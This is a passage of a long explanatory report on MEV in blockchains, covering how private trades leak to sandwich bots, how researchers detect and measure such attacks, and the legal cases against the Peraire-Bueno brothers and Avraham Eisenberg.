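This evidence shows that the auctions revealed enough to make the attacks possible, but it does not prove that the attacker learned of any particular trade through them. The data on Blink begin only in August 2025, and the researchers could not trace 61 per cent of the victims up to February 2025 to any auction. Flashbots supplied the Blink data, employs one of the researchers and runs MEV-Share, which competes with Blink, so independent confirmation of the Blink results would be useful.

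Many victims had little to gain from an auction. Heimbach and colleagues ruled out any profitable trade directly afterwards for 62 per cent of the 31,259 victims they could test, often because no other exchange pool held one of the tokens. They found only 484 cases in which a simple arbitrage would have been profitable after gas fees, though more complicated trades might have worked in others. They recommend that auctions keep a transaction hidden when a rebate is unlikely.

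#### Leaks through discarded blocks

Ethereum still occasionally discards a block, now usually because it arrives too late, and this makes any private transactions in it public. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private swaps exposed this way between January 2024 and June 2026. Bots sandwiched 2,875 of these swaps when the swaps were included in a later block.

Someone had rebroadcast most of these victims' transactions in the public mempool before the attack. The median attack on these transactions made a profit of one cent, because competing bots paid 76 per cent of their revenue in fees. When a trade had appeared only in the discarded block, bots paid 11 per cent of their revenue in fees and the median profit was $37. The researchers could calculate profits for fewer than half of the attacks, but the difference suggests that a leak is worth more to a bot when few other bots notice it.

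### Attacks on other networks

Heimbach and colleagues also counted 28.0 million sandwich attacks on Solana, a blockchain without a public mempool. This number is not directly comparable with the 30,607 on Ethereum, where they counted only attacks on trades sent privately. They treated every Solana trade as protected because the network sends transactions only to the validators due to produce the next few blocks. Solana's designers chose this arrangement mainly for speed.

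Even so, the attacks on Solana were a much larger business, with 8,631 bots making about $345 million after fees. Many validators used software from Jito, a company whose system held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds before forwarding them. At first, bots could read pending trades during this delay. While they had this access, half of the attacks took place in blocks from validators that had more than their expected share of attacks.

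Jito closed this feature in March 2024, but daily attacks later rose to about 46,000. They settled near 20,000 after Solana's backers withdrew support from validators they suspected of helping the bots. By then, validators with an unusually high number of attacks accounted for only 2 per cent of the total.

Victims were increasingly concentrated among users of certain trading applications. Users of one, Axiom, made up 41 per cent of victims in the second quarter of 2025, far above the application's share of trades. Nearly all of these victims' transactions carried a Jito setting meant to prevent others from trading ahead of them. The setting works only within Jito's own bundles, but most of the attacks showed no sign of using these. Axiom's users may also have attracted bots by trading obscure tokens in small pools, so the figures do not prove that the application leaked their trades.

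Tron, another blockchain, leaves pending transactions public but orders them by arrival time, which is supposed to prevent anyone from paying for an earlier place. Researchers still found 38,567 sandwich attacks. The bots probably spotted a trade as it spread across the network and used faster connections to reach the block producer first.

On Base, a rollup with no public mempool, a software fault exposed pending transactions in August 2023, and one bot made 202 attacks in 16 days. A bot active in early 2025 seems to have needed no leak, because it could predict the next trade from those already on the chain. Three wallets were spending similar amounts of WETH on a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times in all. The bot bought each token one or two blocks ahead of them and sold it soon afterwards. Only about half of its attacks made a profit, and together they brought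 in $206.

The researchers found no persistent attackers on Arbitrum, whose design resembles Base's, or on Monad, which resembles Solana. Monad had been open for only seven months.

### Encrypted mempools and builder separation in the protocol

An encrypted mempool would let users broadcast transactions without revealing their contents. In one common design, a group of parties share the decryption key, and enough of them must cooperate to decrypt a transaction. They do so only once its place in the block is fixed, so bots and builders would have to commit to an order before they could read the trades.

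Encryption would not help if a wallet or submission service leaked the trade before it was encrypted, and it would not have protected the predictable traders on Base. It would also prevent honest arbitrage bots from reacting to a pending trade, which could delay price corrections and reduce users' rebates. Searchers' programs could instead run inside secure hardware, where they can read a full transaction and bid to trade after it but cannot pass its contents to anyone outside.

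In September 2026, Heimbach and colleagues described encrypted mempools as increasingly practical, but none of the six networks they studied relied on one. Anyone could still read Ethereum's public mempool, and users who wanted privacy had to trust a submission service and at least one builder.

Ethereum's protocol also did not yet include builder separation. The Glamsterdam upgrade, which would add it, had no date for the live network as of late November. The change would reduce the need to trust relays, but builders would still receive readable transactions, and order-flow auctions could still show them to searchers.

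## Measuring bot activity after the fact

Private submission hides a trade only until it executes. Afterwards, anyone can download the trade from the chain and compare it with the trades around it. But the chain does not label any swap as an attack. To count sandwich attacks, researchers define one as a pattern of swaps, search millions of blocks for that pattern, and then decide which matches to accept as attacks.

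### Three rules for finding a sandwich attack

Heimbach and colleagues used three rules to count attacks on six blockchains.

1. An account trades in a pool and later reverses the trade, reselling what it bought to within 1 per cent. In between, at least one other account trades in the same direction as the first trade. On Ethereum and similar networks, the two trades must be within five blocks of each other.
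2. A transaction can have only one role, so a trade that forms part of one suspected attack cannot also count as the victim of another.
3. The bot must have made at least 100 sandwiches. At least 60 per cent of them must have made a profit before fees, and their trades must make up at least 25 per cent of all the bot's swaps.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH and 100,000 units of an invented token, TOK, and charges no fee. Four accounts trade in it.

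| Step | Block | Account | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 2 ETH | 1,961 TOK |
| 2 | 1 | B | 5 ETH | 4,581 TOK |
| 3 | 2 | A | 1,961 TOK | 2.20 ETH |
| 4 | 2 | M | 1 ETH | 902 TOK |
| 5 | 2 | C | 3 ETH | 2,606 TOK |
| 6 | 3 | M | 900 TOK | 1.06 ETH |

A's trades around B and M's trades around C both fit the first rule. If A had sold only 1,900 TOK, about 3 per cent less than it bought, its trades would not have fit the rule.

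Both matches also satisfy the second rule. But if B had sold its 4,581 TOK straight after step 5, its purchase would have looked like the start of an attack on C, so B could not have counted as A's victim. Since nobody else traded between A's two transactions, A's attack would not have been counted.

The third rule requires each account's full history. Suppose A has made 400 sandwiches, 350 of them profitable, and the 800 trades in those sandwiches are 80 per cent of its swaps. A stays in the count. M has 4,000 matches, but their 8,000 trades are only 0.8 per cent of its million swaps. M is probably a high-frequency trader that sometimes happens to buy just before someone else. The rule removes M as a false positive, although C got the same poor price whatever M intended.

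The same rule can exclude real attackers. On Base, two bots with 74 sandwiches each met every condition except the minimum of 100. Heimbach and colleagues wrote that these bots "plausibly attack", but left them out to guard against coincidence. Including them would have raised the sandwich count on Base from 1,889 to 2,037. An operator could stay below the minimum by changing contracts often, unless researchers linked the contracts.

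### How the thresholds change the count

Heimbach and colleagues also include a table showing how many sandwiches they would have counted with different thresholds for the share of a bot's swaps that must belong to sandwiches. The other conditions stay the same.

| Minimum share of swaps | Ethereum, public trades | Ethereum, private trades | Tron | Solana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.74 million | 31,018 | 38,694 | 34.9 million |
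| 25% (used) | 1.79 million | 30,607 | 38,567 | 28.0 million |
| 33% | 0.76 million | 30,607 | 28,129 | 24.3 million |
| 50% | 0.57 million | 30,607 | 28,129 | 18.0 million |

The choice of minimum hardly affects the count of attacks on private Ethereum trades, but it greatly affects the count for public trades. Raising the minimum from 25 to 33 per cent would remove more than half of the attacks on public trades, mostly by excluding one bot that made 985,291 sandwiches. The trades in those sandwiches were 29.3 per cent of the bot's swaps.

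The researchers chose a threshold of 25 per cent because every bot they had verified by hand was above it. This supports including those bots but is weaker evidence for excluding bots below the threshold. Lowering it to 10 per cent would add almost a million attacks to the public count, from only 42 more bots. The 1 per cent limit on the difference between purchase and resale matters much less. Tightening it to 0.1 per cent would remove at most about 0.2 per cent of the selected attacks on Ethereum, Tron and Base.

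Some attackers on Solana seem to avoid the standard pattern on purpose. They buy with one account, transfer the tokens to another and sell from there, or they split the sale into several parts. Heimbach and colleagues added rules to catch these variants. One attacker sold 71.4 per cent of its tokens almost immediately and the rest in nine trades over the next 120 slots, the short periods in which Solana produces blocks. The attacker may have spread out the sales to avoid detection or to get a better price.

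A detector can also find a real attack but miscount its victims. If several users trade between the bot's two transactions, Heimbach and colleagues count them all, though the bot probably targeted only one. On Solana, 36 per cent of the sandwiches enclosed more than one victim.

### Estimates of the total taken

An early estimate of the profits, in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021), was that traders made $540.54 million from sandwich attacks, liquidations and arbitrage on Ethereum in the 32 months to August 2021. The money went to 11,289 addresses, and $174.34 million of it came from 750,529 sandwich attacks.

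Qin and colleagues' sandwich rules were stricter about time and looser about quantity. Both of the bot's trades had to be in the same block as the victim's, so the rules would miss A's attack in the example, where A sold one block later. The amount resold could differ from the amount bought by up to 10 per cent, though the two were equal in 80.4 per cent of the attacks they found. They did not claim to have found every attack or every way of extracting value.

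Chi, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* that fixed patterns like these produce many false positives and false negatives. They put the total extracted before September 2022 at about $675 million. Mancino and Sevim attribute this estimate to the paper's new detection method, but Chi and colleagues give it as background before they introduce the method. The difference between this total and $540.54 million is therefore poor evidence of how much the older rules missed, especially since the larger total covers an extra year.

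A more general method is to look for money that returns to its starting point. Piet, Fairoze and Weaver (2022), in *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines*, drew every transfer in a block as a link between two accounts. They searched for cycles in which an account began with one currency, exchanged it for at least one other and ended with the first. The transfers had to be in chronological order, and every change of currency had to be a recorded swap. This definition let them find both arbitrage and sandwich attacks without specifying each pattern separately.

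The method also deals with trades that do not balance exactly. In the paper's example, an account exchanges 100 units of currency D for 90 units of L, then sells 92 units of L for 110 of D. It has gained 10 units of D and lost 2 of L, so its balances alone do not show a clear profit. Piet and colleagues count only the 90 units of L that went all the way round. Those brought in

110 × 90 / 92 = 107.6 units of D,

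for a profit of 7.6. This is an approximation, because the price would have been different for a smaller sale.

In 12 days of February 2022, the researchers found 29,571 cases, worth about $6.4 million in total. Sandwich attacks made up 63.2 per cent of the profit. They report no false positives, but because their method required recorded swaps, they would have missed any exchange that their program could not decode.

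### Arbitrage against centralised exchanges

These methods all need both trades of an arbitrage to be on the chain, so they miss arbitrage with centralised exchanges, which puts only one trade there. Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib (2024), in *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance*, identified $132 billion of trades between September 2022 and October 2023 that were probably half of an arbitrage with another market. They made up more than a quarter of the volume on Ethereum's five largest decentralised exchanges. Some of the other halves may have been on other blockchains, but the researchers presume that most were on centralised exchanges.

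To study these trades, the three researchers collected 77 million swaps and obtained labels for those already identified as sandwich attacks, liquidations or on-chain arbitrage. They also gathered data on which transactions were private, what each block earned and second-by-second prices on Binance, a large centralised exchange. An arbitrageur wants to be among the first to trade after a price moves elsewhere and to hide the trade from rivals, so a private purchase early in a block, just after the price on Binance has risen, is probably arbitrage. It could also be an ordinary purchase by someone reacting to the same news, and nobody outside Binance can rule that out by checking whether the buyer sold there.

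On 16 October 2023, the price of ETH on Binance moved by more than 0.6 per cent in less than ten seconds, and that of bitcoin by more than 1.3 per cent. Shortly afterwards, builders began to bid much more for the right to supply the next block. The highest bids came from rsync-builder and beaverbuild, which earlier research had linked to arbitrage between on-chain and outside exchanges. The timing suggests that they were bidding for the chance to trade on the price difference, though it does not prove that any particular swap was arbitrage.

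Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib also derive the largest profit that a trader could make from a given price difference. For a constant-product pool with reserves x and y, it is

profit = L × (√P_on − √((1 − f)(1 − g)P_off))² / ((1 − f)√P_on).

Here L is √(xy), P_on is the price in the pool, and P_off is the higher price on the other exchange. The pool charges a fee of f, and the other exchange charges a fee of g.

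For example, in a pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, with f at 0.3 per cent and g at 0.1 per cent, the trader can profit only if the outside price is at least about 0.4 per cent above the pool's price of 2,000 USDC. If the outside price is 2,020 USDC, the most profitable trade is to spend about 5,970 USDC on ETH, which earns 18 USDC before paying the builder. Doubling the price difference, with an outside price of 2,040 USDC, raises the profit about sevenfold, to 126 USDC.

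Nobody can see the sale, so researchers have to assume when and where the trader sold. A small error in the assumed price can eliminate most of the estimated profit. If the trader made the same purchase but sold at 2,015 USDC instead of 2,020, the profit would be about 3 USDC instead of 18.

Volume is also a poor guide to profit for these trades. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025), the source of the $233.8 million estimate for the 19 months to March 2025, covers 7.2 million trades with a total volume of $241.7 billion. The average trade was worth about $33,600 and brought in $32, or roughly 0.1 per cent of its value. The estimate covers only 19 searchers whose addresses the researchers could label.

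*Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026) predicts the volume of arbitrage from a model in which prices sometimes jump. For one Uniswap pool, the prediction was slightly larger than the volume researchers had measured. The paper suggests that the usual rules for finding these trades may be too strict and miss some, but the model may also overestimate the volume. The two figures are close enough to support the scale of the measured volume, but they don't show that researchers classified each trade correctly.

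### Failed attempts and payments to builders

A profit estimate that covers only completed attacks omits some of the bots' losses. Piet and colleagues describe a bot that detected a user's attempt to buy a token called LOOKS with 59.4 ETH. The bot first bought LOOKS with 34.7 ETH, which raised the price so much that the user's purchase failed. The bot then sold at a loss of 0.43 ETH. A detector that counts a sandwich attack only if the victim's trade succeeded would miss this loss.

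Fees for attempts that achieve nothing can change the result even more, as Pahari and colleagues found for bots on Optimism and Base.

Researchers must also subtract what the bot paid for its place in the block. It can pay through the gas fee or send ETH directly to the block's producer, and the chain records both, but not payments made elsewhere. A single payment may also cover several attacks. Heimbach and colleagues found many bots that each used one pair of transactions to attack users in two pools at once. Their detector counts this as two sandwiches, but the bot pays only one set of fees, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

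The calculation becomes harder if one company controls both the searcher and the builder, an arrangement that Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib found for several builders. Suppose a searcher makes 10 ETH and pays its own builder 9.8 ETH, and the builder pays the validator 7 ETH. An outsider who does not know about the connection would conclude that the searcher earned only 0.2 ETH, but the company has made 3 ETH.

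#### Bots run by miners

Under the mining system, the same problem arose when miners ran bots themselves. In their data, Piet and colleagues found that miners received about two thirds of the profits. Many bots paid the miner nearly all their profit, most commonly about 98 per cent. In one sandwich attack, the bot made 6 ETH and paid 5.92 ETH of it in fees.

The researchers suspected that miners controlled these bots and could therefore pay almost the whole profit in fees to themselves. They classified any case with fees above 95 per cent of the profit as "miner-driven" and attributed most of the miners' MEV income to such bots. They acknowledged that this was speculative, but supported it with the finding that 97 per cent of the transactions in these cases were private, compared with 79 per cent in the others.

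Competition among independent searchers could produce the same pattern. Searchers who used Flashbots also submitted their transactions privately, and rival bids could push the winning payment close to the full profit. Piet and colleagues found the same contracts paying several mining pools, as would be normal for an independent searcher seeking a place in any miner's block. The two accounts that Weintraub and colleagues linked to Flexpool and F2Pool are better evidence of miners' own bots, because each account's attacks appeared in only one pool's blocks.

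For some other bots, the chain shows no payment to the miner. The miner may have run the bot and kept the profit at the bot's address, or an independent operator may have paid the miner privately. In either case, some of the profit that appears on the chain to belong to bots would belong to miners.

### Concentration and the grouping of addresses

Recent studies find that a few searchers do most of the trading, at least in arbitrage against centralised exchanges. Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib attribute more than 80 per cent of the volume they identified to eleven searchers. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* attributes 49.2 per cent to two of them.

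*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* reports that the market became more concentrated during the 19 months it covers, as smaller searchers lost business and some left. It measures this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the market shares. Four searchers with a quarter of the market each would give

4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

If two of the four turned out to belong to the same company, the index would rise to 0.375 even though the trades were the same. Measuring concentration by address therefore understates it if operators use several addresses, and could overstate it if several operators share a contract.

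Heimbach and colleagues looked for connected bots on Ethereum by comparing their bytecode. They removed embedded data, cut each program into overlapping sequences of three instructions, and grouped programs that shared enough sequences. They then compared the functions each contract offered and checked which accounts had deployed it. They used this method to link the seven bots that specialised in attacks on private trades.

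Most of the bots on Tron had no contract of their own, so the researchers traced the bots' funding. Nine of the twelve received their first funds from the same wallet within 38 days. That wallet paid only 15 addresses in total, so it is unlikely to be an exchange serving unrelated customers. No two of the nine bots attacked users in the same pool, as if someone had divided the pools among them. Four had addresses that began with the same characters, which normally takes deliberate effort.

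None of these nine bots made more than about $85,000 before fees, but together they made about $190,000, more than the second most profitable bot on Tron. The evidence that one operator ran all nine is strong, but it doesn't identify that operator.

### Labels, archives and skilled work

The public ledger made these studies possible, but it worked best for actions that bots repeated thousands of times in a standard form. Decentralised exchanges usually record swaps in a few common formats, so researchers could apply the same rules to millions of them. An unusual action matches none of these rules, so a person has to notice it and work out what happened.

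Even for routine trades, researchers needed labels to interpret the data. Piet and colleagues relied on Etherscan and another public database to translate the instructions sent to contracts. If neither database had a translation, their program skipped the transaction. Once the data were ready, the search for cycles took only 30 minutes on a laptop. Collecting and decoding the transactions was most of the work, and required them to modify an Ethereum node and write their own software.

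They also had to save pending transactions as they arrived, because the chain does not record which transactions were public before being added to a block. A comparison with three other nodes suggested that their own had missed only 0.1 per cent of the transactions the others received, but network failures left two gaps of about an hour in their record. Heimbach and colleagues relied mainly on the Flashbots archive, and treated its coverage as poor in any hour when it held fewer than half the usual number of transactions.

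Some of the evidence came from companies that could stop providing it. Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib obtained builders' bids from relays, which reported the data themselves. The researchers could check the winning payments against the chain. Three relays run by the company bloXroute stopped providing bids, so their data end in January 2023. The finished blocks are still public, but they do not contain the losing bids.

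## Tracing exploits to people

Statistical studies of the chain identify only addresses, but a lawsuit or prosecution needs a named person. Investigators start from the transaction that took the money and follow its effects until they find an exchange account, a server log or another record that leads to the person who sent it.

### Replaying the transaction and following the money

Every Ethereum node gets the same result from the same inputs, so an investigator can rerun an old transaction and see how it worked. The replay has to start from the ledger as it stood just before that transaction, because an earlier transaction in the same block may have prepared the exploit.

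Tracing software lists each call from one contract to another as the transaction runs, along with the data and any ETH sent with it. The list can be very long, so the investigator also compares every account's balances before and after the transaction. Suppose a lending contract loses 500 ETH, an exchange pool gains 20 ETH and an unfamiliar account gains 480 ETH. The investigator looks for the call that released the 500 ETH, which often shows the flaw, and then traces where the 480 ETH went.

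Later transfers from that account are public too, but following them soon requires judgement, because one ETH is the same as any other. Suppose an account receives 100 stolen ETH, then 100 legitimate ETH, and pays 100 ETH to an exchange. A first-in, first-out rule treats the whole payment as stolen, while a proportional rule treats half of it as stolen. Nothing on the chain shows which rule is right. If the thief moves the money across a bridge, the investigator may also have to match a deposit on one network with a withdrawal on another by amount and time.

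### Grouping addresses

A thief may use many addresses, so investigators look for signs that one person controls several. An exchange usually gives each customer a personal deposit address. If two accounts keep sending money to the same deposit address, one customer probably controls both, though one account could belong to someone paying that customer. Shared contract code and funding sources are also clues, and Heimbach and colleagues used both to link bots.

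Grouping can split one person's addresses or merge two people's. A wrong merger is more dangerous in an investigation because it can point to an innocent person. The risk grows with the size of the search. If an investigator checks N unrelated addresses, and each matches a clue by chance with probability q, then

expected false matches = N × q.

A clue that only one unrelated address in 10,000 would share still produces about 100 false matches in a search of a million addresses.

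Errors also build up as an investigator moves from one address to the next. In a chain of ten links, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

The error rate in a real case is hard to measure, since operators rarely publish a list of their addresses for comparison.

### Mixing services and records off the chain

A mixing service breaks the visible link between the address that pays money in and the one that takes it out. Tornado Cash, for example, takes ETH deposits in fixed sizes of up to 100 ETH. A depositor can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by supplying a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits and have not already withdrawn it. The proof does not reveal which deposit was theirs, so an investigator choosing among 1,000 equally likely deposits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right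 one.

Tracing is more likely to succeed when people use a mixer carelessly. The thief who robbed jaredfromsubway.eth put 3,000 ETH into Tornado Cash, which takes at least 30 deposits. If 30 withdrawals of 100 ETH then reached a single address within a few days, they would stand out. Hu and Ruan warn that private transfers can still leak information through their timing, reused addresses, transfers across bridges and the websites people use to make them.

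Investigators usually need an off-chain record to connect an address to a name. Many exchanges check their customers' identities, and a court can order an exchange to hand over its records. A website or wallet service may have logged the IP address of the person who sent a transaction. Sometimes the exploiter makes a mistake, such as using an address already linked to their name.

### The April 2023 trap for sandwich bots

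In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. Like the attackers with fake tokens, they used bait, but they also ran the validator that proposed the block.

UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* and BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describe how the scheme worked:

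1. The brothers broadcast eight bait transactions, timed for when their own validator would propose a block. Bots prepared to sandwich these trades.
2. A relay called Ultrasound offered the validator a block containing these trades. As usual, the relay kept the contents hidden until the validator signed the block's header.
3. The validator signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero, so the block could not be valid. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents.
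4. The network rejected the invalid block, which left the brothers free to publish another. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait purchases with sales of the same tokens.

The bots relied on bundles to keep each purchase together with its later sale. But a bundle is only an instruction to whoever assembles the block. Each transaction in it is signed separately, so the brothers could reuse the bots' signed purchases without the rest of the bundle.

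An invented example shows why the bots lost so much. A pool holds 100 ETH and 100,000 units of a token, TOK, and charges no fee. The people setting the trap already own 450,000 TOK.

| Step | ETH in pool | TOK in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100,000 | |
| Bot buys with 100 ETH | 200 | 50,000 | 50,000 TOK |
| Trap-setters sell 450,000 TOK | 20 | 500,000 | 180 ETH |
| Bot sells its 50,000 TOK | 18.18 | 550,000 | 1.82 ETH |

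Without the bot's purchase, the trap-setters' sale would have brought in 81.82 ETH. They gain an extra 98.18 ETH, which is exactly what the bot loses.

Ethereum penalised the brothers' validator for signing two blocks in the same slot. Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts 'Code Is Law' on trial* reports that the penalty was 1 ETH, then worth $1,800, and the profit was almost 14,000 times as large.

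### What the chain and the other evidence showed

An indictment unsealed in May 2024 charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. Wire fraud is the federal crime of using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception.

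The chain recorded the bots' purchases, the brothers' sales, the order of the trades and the later transfers of the proceeds. It also showed that one validator key had signed two different headers for the same slot, because Ethereum's penalty procedure publishes both. These records did not identify who controlled the key or show what that person had intended.

Prosecutors turned to other records for that. Protos reports that the brothers had set up two companies in advance as part of running the validators. The indictment also cited online searches for "how to wash crypto" and for centralised exchanges that do not check customers' identities. It alleged that the brothers refused requests to return the money. They moved it through several wallets before it reached the companies' exchange accounts, and foreign authorities ordered $3 million frozen along the way.

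The company records could help show who ran the validator, and the searches could suggest that the brothers expected trouble. But the defence presented the trades as a legitimate strategy, so the case depended on whether the brothers had deceived anyone. A search about hiding money is weak evidence of that, because people may hide money they got without deceiving anyone.

Prosecutors also needed evidence of what other participants could rely on a validator to do. Before the trial, the defence asked the judge to limit Bert Miller of Flashbots to technical testimony. The defence planned to object to any mention of wider Ethereum "rules" or what was expected of an "honest" validator.

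### The mistrial and the acquittal

The brothers had already moved to dismiss the case. Their *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) argued that they had no fair warning that such trades could be criminal, that the indictment identified no false statement, and that the bots' own pre-programmed trades had caused the losses. Judge Jessica Clarke denied the motions in July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025), she held that the novelty of the case did not make it unconstitutional and that she needed more facts to decide whether the brothers had fair warning.

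After a trial of nearly four weeks, the jury failed to agree on a verdict in November 2025. Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO* reports that prosecutors wanted to retry the brothers. Instead, Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, after considering whether the trial evidence, read in the prosecution's favour, could support a conviction.

Her main reason was that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, which is a false statement capable of influencing the recipient's decision. The law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains how she applied this to each part of the scheme.

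The bait transactions were not a promise to the bots of a place in any particular bundle, and they executed less than a minute later. The signed header was harder to dismiss, because the brothers knew the block was invalid. But a validator that signs a header and then publishes a different block can lose part of its deposit. Prosecutors had not shown that the signature was a promise to publish a valid block, since it could equally have been a commitment to propose the block or pay the penalty.

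The zeroed fields were false, but the relay never checked them, so Clarke found that they had not affected its behaviour. The software fault that made the scheme possible therefore also helped the brothers' defence.

Clarke also rejected a comparison with spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they execute. Spoofing can be fraudulent because it creates a false appearance of supply or demand on regulated markets that prohibit the practice. She found no comparable rules binding Ethereum users. In the ruling, quoted in Protos' *Code is Law*, she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The trial evidence described how the software worked but did not establish enforceable rules of conduct.

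Clarke acquitted the brothers but left open whether their conduct "violated uncharged crimes", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The Rage had found it strange that prosecutors did not charge the brothers with hacking, since the pair had used a software vulnerability to read private transactions.

The acquittal nevertheless ended this case. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

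### The Mango Markets case

Clarke relied on an earlier ruling in the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who withdrew more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on Solana, in October 2022. Eisenberg controlled two accounts that traded with each other in contracts tied to the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on the exchanges from which Mango took its prices. As the price rose, the account on the buying side of the contracts showed a profit of

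number of contracts × (new price − purchase price).

For example, 100 million contracts bought at 4 cents would show a profit of $46 million once the price reached 50 cents. Mango's software counted such unrealised profits as collateral, so Eisenberg could borrow other users' deposits against them. The price then fell, and the collateral no longer covered the loans.

Within days, Eisenberg said publicly that he had been part of the team behind the trades, and called them legal. Investigators therefore did not have to depend on address grouping to identify him.

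In April 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions in May 2025 for two different reasons.

The judge overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. A federal trial must normally take place in a district where part of the crime occurred. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found too little connection between his conduct and the Southern District of New York. The public record of the trades could not resolve this, because a transaction does not record where its sender was or where it legally took place.

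Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved a materially false representation. Mango's software lent automatically against an account's calculated value, and the market prices it used were real, even though Eisenberg's own purchases had raised them. Clarke later drew on the ruling to find that users' expectations of how a crypto system works do not by themselves create promises.

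Prosecutors had more options after this outcome than they had against the Peraire-Bueno brothers. A dismissal for improper venue does not prevent a new trial in the right district. Prosecutors could also appeal the wire fraud acquittal, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. In November 2026 Clarke was still relying on the 2025 ruling, and Steptoe mentions no later decision that changed it.

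### How often investigators succeed

To calculate how often the people behind exploits are identified, we would normally divide by the total number of exploits. Public reports are a very poor guide to that total for attacks on trading bots, since they covered only three of the 104 attacks that Yang and colleagues found.

The share of stolen money recovered has a different denominator, the total value taken, so a few large thefts could dominate it. In the Peraire-Bueno case, foreign authorities froze $3 million of about $25 million, or 12 per cent. Nobody recovered any of the $7.5 million taken from jaredfromsubway.eth. Eisenberg returned roughly $67 million, more than half of what he had taken, after negotiating with Mango's users.

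These cases drew public attention because they were large or unusual, so their average would not show what happens in a typical exploit. They also include different kinds of recovery. An exchange can freeze money that investigators have traced to it, but an exploiter whom no one has identified may also return funds for a bounty or to avoid a lawsuit.

The number of prosecutions is also a poor guide to how often people are identified, because prosecutors may know who took the money but decide that no law clearly covers the conduct. UA.News describes the Peraire-Bueno case as the first US criminal case over MEV. By then, Ethereum's sandwich bots had made well over a million attacks, and the brothers' alleged victims operated such bots. None of these cases gives a reliable rate of identification, recovery or prosecution.

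### The legal status of ordinary sandwich attacks

No ruling in either case decided whether a sandwich attack is legal. The Peraire-Bueno prosecution treated the bots' operators as victims, and the *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* notes that the indictment described their strategy as seeking "profitable arbitrage opportunities". The brothers, who had an obvious interest as defendants, alleged that the same bots were predatory and manipulated the market.

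The case for treating sandwich attacks as illegal starts from traditional finance, where front-running is often illegal (Ramos and Ellul, 2023, *The MEV Saga*). Typically, a broker who knows that a client is about to place a large order trades first. A sandwich bot likewise profits from knowing about an order that will move the price, at the user's expense. It is also hard to argue that the user consented. According to BTC-ECHO, Clarke remarked that nobody who puts a trade in the public mempool would agree to a sandwich attack.

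The comparison with a broker is weaker because a broker uses nonpublic information and owes the client a duty, while a bot that reads the public mempool uses information available to anyone running a node, and its operator has no relationship with the user. The bot also makes no statement to the user, and both of its trades are real. On Clarke's reasoning, a wire fraud charge against the operator of an ordinary sandwich bot would therefore face much the same problem as the charge against the brothers.

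It is also unclear what the user has legally lost, since they still receive at least the minimum they agreed to accept. Ramos and Ellul distinguish between someone deprived of what was rightfully theirs and someone whose trade became less profitable because the market moved. A bot's operator would say that the user is in the second group. The user could reply that the bot moved the market only because it had detected their order.

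Market manipulation may be a more promising charge than wire fraud because some forms of it do not require a false statement. For those forms, prosecutors can instead show that a trader deliberately created an artificial price. The judge in the Eisenberg case overturned the manipulation conviction because of where the trial took place, so his ruling did not settle whether the trades were manipulation or clarify how this law applies to automated markets.

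Builders and submission services are easier to compare with brokers, because they can read users' private orders. They may also make promises that a court could enforce. Steptoe suggests that clearer exchange rules or binding terms might have brought the brothers' conduct closer to spoofing. By the same logic, if a service promised to keep trades secret and then sold them to a sandwich bot, prosecutors would have a specific statement to challenge.

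Ramos and Ellul report that the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, had raised concerns about MEV and asked for further research and suitable regulation. They doubt that penalties would deter a large, dispersed group of pseudonymous miners, even though anyone can see front-running on the chain. Ramos and Ellul consider it more practical to regulate a few central parties. Such rules could apply to a builder that attacks its own customers, but would not directly stop an anonymous bot that finds its victims in the public mempool.

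## Whether exposure changed how bots and validators behave

Prosecutors have charged few bot operators, but exposure could also restrain operators through shame or lost business. The effect should depend on how much each party has to lose.

### Complaints to a pseudonymous bot

Daian and colleagues found public comments in which victims of the bot they ranked first appealed to its operator's sympathy. One said they were a single parent in a job they hated and asked for mercy. Another claimed to have been trading a whole village's money. The researchers report no refund or reply. They also do not date the comments, so we cannot tell from their account whether the bot behaved differently afterwards.

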